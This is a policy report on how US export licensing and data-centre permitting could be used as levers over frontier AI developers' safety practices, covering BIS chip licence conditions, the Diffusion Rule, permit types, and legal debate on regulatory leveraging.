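# Export controls and data-centre permits as levers over frontier AI developers

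## The approvals frontier AI developers depend on

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train and sell a model, they need specialised chips, data centres with enough electricity to run those chips, and, in practice, customers and employees from abroad. Much of this depends on government approval. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether advanced chips and certain kinds of technology may go to foreigners. Cities, counties, states, utilities and several federal agencies decide whether a data centre may be built and start operating.

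Officials can use export controls and data-centre permits to influence AI developers' safety practices, even though legislators did not write these powers for that purpose. A company that needs an approval has reason to listen to whoever can refuse it. In this report, a lever is a power that officials use to change conduct outside the law's own purpose. Safety practices are how a developer tests its models for dangers, what safeguards and security it puts around them, and when it releases them.

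Some laws regulate the same conduct directly. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, made California the first state to put broad safety and transparency duties on developers of advanced models, according to the National Law Review. The bill's text, archived in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but they do not need the state's consent before releasing a model.

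The Commerce Department's June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models is an example of indirect governance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department most likely relied on export control law, which governs what may leave the country. The order applied to one company, whereas California's SB 53 applies in advance to every company above a stated size and names the dangers it addresses.

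### Chips, power and people

SB 53 also defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. That takes an enormous amount of hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. These estimates are rough, with a 90% range for OpenAI of 1.25 million to nearly 2.2 million. The figure for OpenAI's electricity use is more certain because the company disclosed it. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts, roughly what 1.5 million American homes draw, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

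All this computing produces a set of model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers therefore have to consider who can access the weights, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.

A developer that installs chips in Texas needs a building and power there, but no export licence, because it isn't exporting anything. If the chips go to a data centre abroad, the exporter may need a licence from the Commerce Department, depending on the chip and the country. The department's rules can also apply when a developer shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office. They may also apply when it sells a model's services to a customer overseas, though this is less settled.

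### Export controls and licences

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to foreign persons. The United States uses bans and permissions because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Three departments share the licensing. State handles weapons, Treasury handles sanctions, and Commerce handles most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use items, and Commerce licenses them through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

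BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the President broad power over dual-use exports and has no expiry date. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, last expired in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency.

The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the introductory part of the regulations, they cover not only dual-use items but also purely civilian ones and some purely military ones that the separate arms rules leave out. They can also apply to American products that a foreign buyer resells and to foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content.

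An export control rule sets a general requirement, for example that chips above a certain performance need a licence for certain countries. A licence is the government's permission for a particular exporter to send particular items to a particular recipient. According to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, 95 percent of products need no licence. For the rest, the requirement can come from the combination of item and destination, from the buyer or the intended use, or from an embargo on a country. The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under its licensing policy and can refer it to the Defense Department for evaluation. An exporter can appeal a refusal.

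BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter specifies the transaction or product that now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Export controls affect a developer's staff mainly through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which dates from before 2013, justifies the rule on the grounds that working side by side in a laboratory is the best way to pass on technical know-how. The FAQs list US citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum as exempt. For anyone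 else, the company needs a licence if sending the same technology to that person's country would require one. The person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian engineer with permanent residence in Britain counts as British. The bureau's newer *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines Foreign Persons* keeps the same test. Published information generally falls outside the regulations, so a company that keeps its methods secret is more exposed to them than one that publishes.

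Export controls are harder to apply to foreign customers, who use a chatbot over the internet and never receive the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein points out that the controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. The Biden administration briefly put the weights themselves on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule.

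### What a large data centre needs

No single agency controls data-centre construction the way BIS controls exports. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for a committee hearing that August, is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center." The Congressional Research Service found in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) that no one federal permit applies to every project. Siting is mostly a state and local matter, and federal agencies get involved when a project affects federal land or wetlands, or involves interstate pipelines or nuclear power. The main approvals are listed below.

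| Approval | What it settles | Who grants it | Who usually applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning, or a conditional (also "special") use permit | Whether a data centre may stand on the site, and with what limits on noise, size and distance from neighbours | City or county | Landowner or builder |
| Environmental review | What harm the project would do; a study that precedes other approvals, not a permit in itself | The federal agency with a permit or lease to give; in some states, a state or local agency | Whoever wants the underlying permit |
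| Air permit | Emissions from on-site turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Owner or operator of the machines |
| Water approvals | New rights to draw water, discharges, and the filling of wetlands | State water agencies; usually the Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | Site owner or water supplier |
| Grid connection | How much power the site gets, when, and who pays for new lines | Local utility or transmission provider, under state and federal rules | Site owner, or a utility on its behalf |
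| Federal lease | Use of government land, if the site has any | The agency that manages the land | Company building the campus |

Officials have much more freedom with some of these approvals than with others. In Utah, a project that fits the existing zoning goes through an administrative review, in which staff apply existing standards, generally without a hearing. A project that needs rezoning must go to a public hearing and then to the local government for a decision. Many places have been moving data centres towards the second kind of process. The contractors' association AGC, in *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, reports that local governments increasingly require special or conditional use permits and attach extra conditions, and that some have paused approvals, as New York's governor has done statewide for the largest data centres. States can also take the decision away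 from local governments. A West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from placing any limits on data centres, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

Environmental review also varies by place. A federal decision triggers federal review, so a project on private land that needs no federal permit may avoid it. Some states have their own review laws, which lawyers call "little NEPA" statutes after the National Environmental Policy Act. LexBlog gives California's Environmental Quality Act as an example.

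The air permit matters more than it used to, largely because of the wait for electricity. AGC puts the time for utility coordination and construction at 24 to 60 months or more, while the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them by satellite. Some developers have told the Congressional Research Service's sources that generating their own power is faster than waiting for the grid. Gas turbines are a common way to do this, and they are subject to air permitting. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centres, as the Environmental Protection Agency notes in *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, and a company generally needs the main permit before it starts to build.

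Until recently, air permits were a minor obstacle for data centres. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 but only 184 preconstruction air permits for them, and the vast majority of the state's data-centre permits covered diesel backup engines that rarely run. Permits are harder to get for a plant that burns gas around the clock. Utah requires an approval order once a site's equipment emits 5 tons a year of any of the common pollutants with national limits, and the state must open the draft order to public comment for at least 30 days. Some projects must also monitor the air on the site before construction, which can add about a year.

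At least in Utah, water gives the state less leverage over data centres than public debate might suggest. A data centre that buys from an existing water supplier generally needs no approval from the state's water-rights or drinking-water divisions. If it wants new water rights, it does need approval, and opponents then have 20 days to file a protest. Discharging wastewater directly into a river or groundwater may need a separate permit, with its own comment period. Filling a wetland requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, except in parts of Michigan and New Jersey, where the state issues it.

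Authority over the grid connection is split. A smaller data centre usually connects to local distribution lines, and the local utility studies whether the system can carry it. One that draws several hundred megawatts typically connects to the high-voltage transmission system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for large users. The orders cover sites with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more, and FERC thought each request should be studied within 60 to 90 days, according to the law firm White & Case in *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. FERC claimed no new jurisdiction over the connections. States still control retail power sales and where and how data centres are built, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC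 Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) explains. FERC can therefore change how quickly a data centre gets power and on what terms, but it does not decide whether the site is approved.

### Who applies

The approvals that frontier developers depend on often don't name them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips. SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, also rents out computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

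OpenAI, for example, has signed a 20-year lease for a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, but SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will own and operate the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). SB Energy, rather than OpenAI, asked the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, for help with its Army Corps permit. Sources also disagree about who owns the land. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places the data centre on land leased at the department's own site. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* places it on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land and requests no permitting help from the department. If the notice is right, the data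 centre itself needs no federal lease, which gives the federal government less leverage over it.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) also lists no frontier developer among the partners at a second federal site, in Paducah, Kentucky. The partners are the investor Brookfield, the power company NextEra and three local electricity suppliers.

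An agency that could offer only a wetlands permit would set terms for OpenAI's landlord, and those terms would bind OpenAI only if the landlord wrote them into the lease. Similarly, the exporter of chips, usually a chip seller or a cloud company, must find out whether it needs a licence. For deemed exports, however, the company that releases the technology must apply, so a developer that shares its own controlled technology with foreign staff has to deal with BIS itself.

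## How control over an approval becomes influence over safety practice

Officials have often used their control over an approval to obtain something unrelated to it. The law professors William Kovacic and David Hyman call this "regulatory leveraging" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Leveraging* (2016). In one of their cases, from 2013, the American lender Ally Financial needed two bank regulators to approve a change in its legal status by a deadline. A third agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was investigating whether the car dealers who arranged Ally's loans gave minority borrowers worse terms, though it had no authority over car dealers. According to Ally's former chief executive, the bureau threatened to derail the approvals unless Ally settled, paid $100 million and offered minority borrowers cheaper loans. That is one side's account, but internal memos show that the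 bureau's staff knew the deadline gave Ally a strong reason to settle.

The same steps recur in other industries. A company needs something that only the government can give, and officials have discretion over whether to give it. An agency that must approve every application meeting fixed criteria has little to bargain with. An official then makes a request, and the company learns, openly or by implication, what it could lose by refusing or gain by agreeing. The company complies, and the government calls its compliance voluntary. As the Ally case shows, the official who makes the request does not have to be the one who grants the approval. For example, a White House adviser could ask a developer to change its testing while BIS holds the licence application.

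A threat can be subtle. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) counts as a threat any statement or act by which officials signal to someone they regulate that they want different behaviour. In the 1970s, a chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, pressed them to adopt a "Family Hour" policy to protect children. The broadcasters quickly complied, and he later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts.

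What the government calls an agreement doesn't settle whether the company had a real choice. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Governance by Consent in Health Policy?* (2026), would ask what the company promised, what it got in return, whether either side could walk away, and what would have happened if the company had refused. She draws on the contract doctrine of economic duress, which lets a party cancel an agreement if a wrongful threat left it no reasonable alternative, but not merely because bargaining power was unequal. She adds that a right to sue after the damage is done may not be a reasonable alternative. She accepts, however, that the doctrine may not apply directly to deals with the government.

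### Refusing, delaying, adding conditions and offering speed

Refusal is the most visible form of leverage, but it gives the company a decision to appeal, which delay usually doesn't. An agency can leave an application pending or ask for more information, and the company loses time without being refused. Kovacic and Hyman note that merger reviews rarely end up in court, because the companies want approval immediately.

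An agency can also approve a request with conditions. In 2016 the FCC approved a merger involving the cable company Charter on the condition that Charter follow net neutrality standards that the FCC had not managed to impose through direct regulation. That same year the District of Columbia's utility regulator approved the merger of two power companies on terms that included moving offices to the city, hiring unionised workers and giving at least $1.9 million a year to local charities. When conditions are written down, outsiders can at least read them and courts can review them.

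The gentlest way to use control over an approval is to offer a faster decision in return for a concession. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved a purchase by the engineering company Bosch and, in the same press release, announced that Bosch had given up certain claims in an older patent dispute. Kovacic and Hyman suspect that Bosch gave up the claims to get its merger approved quickly, though the press release did not describe such a deal. A company that turns down the offer keeps its place in the ordinary queue, so it can hardly claim to have been harmed. But if the queue takes two years and its competitors are skipping it, the offer puts nearly as much pressure on the company as a threat of delay.

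Agencies sometimes choose not to use the leverage they have. When the FTC reviewed Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2007, some commentators wanted it to demand better privacy protections in exchange for approval. The commission replied that the sole purpose of merger review was to deal with harm to competition.

### When a developer gives in

A simple inequality describes the developer's choice. It accepts a demand when

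C < p(1 − q)vT + R

- C is what compliance costs the developer, including staff, lost sales and any later release date.
- p is the chance that officials withhold the approval if the developer says no.
- q is the chance that a court then gives relief early enough to prevent the loss.
- v is the cost of each day without the approval.
- T is the number of days lost.
- R is the expected cost of later ill will, such as slower or harsher treatment of other applications.

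The product p(1 − q) is the chance that officials withhold the approval and no court steps in quickly enough. Multiplying it by vT, the cost of the whole delay, gives the expected loss from this dispute, and R covers everything afterwards. When officials offer to speed up an approval instead, T is the time the developer would save by agreeing, and p is the chance that it loses that saving if it declines.

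OpenAI's revenue gives a starting point for v. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to the news report *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. The company was using 1.9 gigawatts, so that is about $10.5 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $29 million a day. The true cost of a delay is probably lower, because an idle data centre uses little electricity and the developer may be able to shift some work to other sites. Revenue is also not profit, and OpenAI still spends more than it takes in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*.

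Suppose a developer has a finished one-gigawatt data centre that needs one more permit, and each day of waiting costs $10 million. Officials want outside testing of its next model and stronger security for the weights, which would cost $100 million in all. The developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will hold up the permit for 90 days if it refuses, and a 20 percent chance that a court would step in quickly enough if they did. It expects later ill will from refusing to cost $20 million. With these illustrative numbers, the expected cost of refusing is 0.3 × 0.8 × $900 million + $20 million, or $236 million. That is more than the $100 million cost of agreeing, so the developer agrees even though it thinks the officials probably wouldn't hold up the permit.

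| Situation | What changes | Most the developer would pay to comply | Response to a $100 million demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Nothing | $236 million | Accepts |
| Courts are too slow to help | q falls to 0 | $290 million | Accepts |
| Courts act quickly | q rises to 0.8 | $74 million | Refuses |
| Another site is ready in 20 days, at an extra cost of $50 million | The loss falls from $900 million to $250 million | $80 million | Refuses |
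| Officials are very unlikely to carry out the threat | p falls to 0.05 | $56 million | Refuses |

This crude model treats court relief as all or nothing, although a judge who stepped in on day 45 would prevent half the loss. It also omits the chance that giving in once will invite further demands, which a careful developer would add to C.

Whatever the numbers, the developer complies if R is larger than C, even when it is certain to win in court, and the less burdensome the demand, the less likely anyone is to test whether officials had the right to make it. In 2005 a small telephone company, Madison River, paid $15,000 to end an FCC investigation into its blocking of internet calls. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, notes that the company admitted no wrongdoing and never conceded that the FCC had any authority over the matter.

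A low C can also make a lever look more effective than it is. A developer that already planned to run a test will agree to it under the slightest pressure, but the pressure hasn't changed what the developer does. Officials have to push hardest for the measures that developers would otherwise skip.

### What makes a lever strong or weak

A developer that can get the same thing elsewhere loses little by refusing a government's conditions. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* why some networks offer few alternatives. Businesses gravitate to hubs that already have many users, and a government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it. They call this the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, which served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

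A government with a hub on its territory has this power only if its domestic laws and agencies let it act. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could both watch the traffic on SWIFT and shut users out, but that on the internet the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. Their term for the power to watch is the "panopticon effect". Export licensing has a similar effect, since an agency that reviews applications learns who is buying what, even if it approves every one.

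By this measure, export controls are a much stronger lever than most local permits, because an American exporter has no alternative to BIS, while a developer that dislikes one county's terms can usually look at another. The difference shrinks as construction goes on. Once the buildings are up and the turbines are waiting for an air permit, moving could delay the project by more than a year, since even the fastest of the largest projects take many months to build. A local official's leverage is therefore greatest late in the project, when v and T are both high.

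Wide discretion makes it easier for officials to refuse an approval, because they can find a lawful-sounding reason, and harder for a court to overturn the refusal, because it has no clear standard to apply. When reviewing mergers, for example, the FCC must by statute consider "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", which Kovacic and Hyman describe as an open-ended invitation to leverage. Staff who review a data centre under existing zoning, by contrast, have little discretion to trade for concessions.

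The best evidence on courts and ill will comes from drug regulation. The law professor Lars Noah described "administrative arm-twisting" in a 1997 article and again in *The Little Agency That Could* (2008). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to send some companies warning letters and advise government buyers to stop dealing with them in the meantime. When a company sued, the agency always argued that the dispute was not ready for a court to hear. The purchasing freeze persuaded a judge to hear such a case only once, so q in the inequality was close to zero.

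Noah also cites a 1993 *Forbes* report that 84 percent of respondents to a survey had held back potentially legitimate complaints about the FDA for fear of retaliation. It is less clear how often the agency retaliated. After a fuller look at five alleged cases, one congressman called the claims "decidedly premature". But R depends on what the company believes will happen, so a reputation for retaliating can be enough.

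Secrecy helps the official because a demand made in a private meeting carries little political risk, and a court can't easily review pressure that left no record. Álvarez Ugarte classifies threats by how public and how formal they are. He finds the private, informal ones hardest for outsiders to detect, so he proposes disclosure of routine contacts between regulators and companies. But secrecy can also weaken a threat, because an official who wants to make an example of one developer needs the others to hear about it.

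All of this assumes that the developer is the applicant. Where a landlord applies, as with OpenAI's Ohio campus, v is the landlord's lost rent and any penalties for late delivery. The landlord could meet a demand about noise or backup generators itself, but it would have to negotiate with the developer to meet one about model testing.

### Whether such pressure can be legitimate

Noah is mostly critical of agency threats. He accepts that a threat is often just a more efficient way to reach a goal that Congress has already authorised, and he objects more strongly to threats that let an agency pursue goals outside its statute. In *Governance by the Backdoor* (2014) he argues that even threats in pursuit of authorised goals have a drawback, because the agency skips the procedural safeguards that would have applied if it had imposed the same requirement directly.

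In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends agencies' use of informal threats in industries that are changing quickly. He argues that when the facts are unclear, a formal rule may lock in a mistake for years, while a threat is easier to revise. Doing nothing gives up public influence while the industry is taking shape. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in settled industries. Brito replies that an agency can also hold inquiries and workshops, or use the expedited procedures that already exist for urgent rules. He adds that an agency that doesn't know the facts can't know whether it should intervene at all.

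Frontier AI changes very fast, which seems to suit Wu's argument, but that argument compares a threat with a rule that the same agency might write. The comparison makes some sense for BIS, which has written rules on model weights before, but much less for a county zoning board, whose job does not include writing rules on model testing and whose staff could not judge whether a developer had complied. Kovacic and Hyman call leveraging a third-best solution at most. They want Congress to authorise it expressly and set its limits, and agencies to explain each use and review the results. They also worry that the law will apply unevenly, since only the companies that happen to need an approval face the demands.

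Farrell and Newman aim to explain how governments coerce through networks, and do not take a position on when a domestic agency may do so. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath applies their idea to domestic government in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026), written after President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI. Heath argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling access to things others need, and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

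Noah worries about companies that would lose too much by resisting, whereas Heath worries that the largest developers may welcome the arrangement. If officials and a few leading companies decide together who gets early access to new models, those companies gain protection from competitors. For them C is negative, so officials don't need to threaten them. The arrangement harms smaller developers and the public, who have no part in these decisions. This is partly a forecast, since Heath describes what an ambitious use of the order could lead to and allows that it may come to nothing.

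An agency that starts with a reasonable demand can later make broader ones. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines an agency that first asks for safeguards against cyberweapons and, under a later administration, asks why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where the government introduced algorithm registration and safety reviews as light requirements, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. An American court would probably strike down a demand for ideological conformity, but a developer would have to sue first, and one with an idle data centre might well comply instead.

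## Licences to export AI chips and the conditions attached to them

One of the most detailed sets of conditions on a chip licence applies to sales of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, to buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review these sales under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet a list of conditions.

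The rule covers chips below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The TPP limit is 21,000, and an H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score well above the limit, so the presumption of denial still applies to them.

### From application to later checks

The exporter applies through BIS's online system, reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, and certifies that the sale won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. For each product, it may export to China and Macau at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

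Most of the other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. It must describe the physical security of the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power over the internet, the exporter must also list any intended users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

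A 1995 executive order lets the departments of Defense, State and Energy review the licence applications BIS receives and gives them 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to interagency committees, and the whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. Time spent waiting for the applicant to supply more information doesn't count towards that limit, so an application can take much longer.

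After a licence is approved, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. If BIS does so, exporters that used the laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they name another. BIS also says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications.

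Under one licence condition, a buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. BIS therefore keeps some control over these models long after the chips have arrived.

### How a licence reaches a developer that rents

American frontier developers don't train their models in China, but they use data centres in other countries to which chip exports need a licence. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to ship Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that it was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Microsoft dealt with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while the two developers only supplied models or bought computing power.

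The licence conditions reach a developer that is a data-centre tenant through contracts. The exporter makes promises to BIS and needs matching promises from the company that runs the data centre. That company then needs its tenants to cooperate, and may have to ask a developer to say who its owners are, who will use the computers, and how it will keep unauthorised people out. If a licence for a Gulf data centre contained the weights condition from the H200 rule, a developer that trained a model there would need BIS's agreement before giving a copy of the model to a business partner that the licence didn't cover.

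The operator has a strong reason to pass these conditions on to its tenants, because a breach could stop it from getting more chips. But the exporter and BIS settle the terms without the developer, which may learn of a problem only when the chips don't arrive.

### Trusted data centres and the Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres abroad. The programme lets American exporters ship certain items to foreign companies that BIS has vetted in advance. A data centre that qualified could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In return, it had to describe its customers and its physical and cyber security, and allow American officials to inspect it. The host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. Companies could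 still apply for ordinary licences instead.

The Biden administration went much further in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It made exceptions for exports to 18 allies and partners and for small amounts of computing power sent to most other countries, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The remaining countries, more than 120, faced national caps on how much computing power they could import.

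The rule would have affected where American companies built data centres. A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could have applied to become a "universal" validated end user, which would have let it build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. It would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. A developer that wanted a very large cluster in a country such as India or the UAE would have had to find a cloud company with room under its limits.

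The rule also required validated data centres to meet baseline security requirements from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It put a new control on the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier developer. Anyone storing such a model on a server abroad would have needed a licence or an exception. The control didn't require the developer to find out what the model could do.

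The rule never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The control on model weights was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models in June 2026.

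BIS did not repeal the whole Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. The law firm adds that after May 2025 companies had been unsure which other parts of the rule still applied. BIS apparently removed the validated end-user scheme for data centres, which an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists among the repealed provisions.

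### Approvals for the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced worldwide caps with deals between governments. In May 2025 it announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE partnership included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the Saudi one involved more than $80 billion in investments between US and Saudi companies (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). At five gigawatts, the campus would use more than twice as much electricity as all of OpenAI did at the end of 2025.

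OpenAI is to be one of the campus's users. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build one gigawatt of the campus for a project called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle would operate. The project needs American export licences because G42 would be importing the chips, so OpenAI has a large stake in licences it is not applying for.

The UAE agreed to protect the chips from diversion, meaning transfer to people who aren't allowed to have them. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This investment term has no obvious connection to the risk that chips will reach China, and resembles the merger conditions about local jobs and charities more than a security safeguard.

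Large approvals took months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment is 7 percent of the yearly total planned for the UAE, although American cloud companies operating there receive chips under their own licences. The department did not publish the full terms, so outsiders can't tell how much they require of tenants such as OpenAI. Publishing them would be an easy improvement, since companies could then see what the government expects before they plan a project.

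### A share of the revenue

In April 2025, BIS used an is-informed letter to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, and BIS then issued the licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had said they expected the money, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

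The obvious legal objection to taking a 15 percent share of revenue is the Constitution's Export Clause, which says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read the clause strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo, which the government had defended as a fee for using harbours. The Court allowed that the government could charge exporters for services, but the amount had to match the services they used, and a charge based on the cargo's value did not. The revenue share has the same weakness, and it is hard to name a service that would justify it. ECRA separately forbids BIS to charge any fee for handling a licence application.

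The government could argue that the companies offered the money voluntarily, so it was not a tax, but that argument would be more convincing if they could have obtained the licences without paying. Nvidia and AMD are the companies best placed to challenge the payments in court. They have little reason to do so, because the licences would give them access to a very large market and they have other applications before the same agency.

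A presidential proclamation in January 2026 put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200. Manufacturers make these chips mainly in Taiwan, but the H200 export rule requires testing in the United States before the chips go to China, so they enter the country and the government can collect the tariff. The rule itself contains no payment condition. This is legally much safer than taking a share of export revenue, although a challenger could still argue that the government brings the chips in mainly to tax them on the way out.

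### The rules in force in late 2026

Since 19 November 2026, licence requirements have targeted particular destinations and customers, a narrower system than the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored its earlier requirements for several groups of countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Exporters who file reports do not need a licence to send chips to those five countries for companies that are based in the United States or owned by a US-based company. The first monthly reporting period began on 1 December, according to Gayed.

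The exemption helps American frontier developers. A cloud company such as Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor generally can't. Developers that need capacity in the region therefore have a reason to rent from an American company.

The new rule also covers remote use. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could therefore rent them in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

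A data centre operator can also come to need a licence after its chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys its chips for local customers, and a year later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company. The operator would then need a licence, even though the original sale was lawful. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. An American developer that rents space in the same building could also suffer if its landlord can no longer buy chips.

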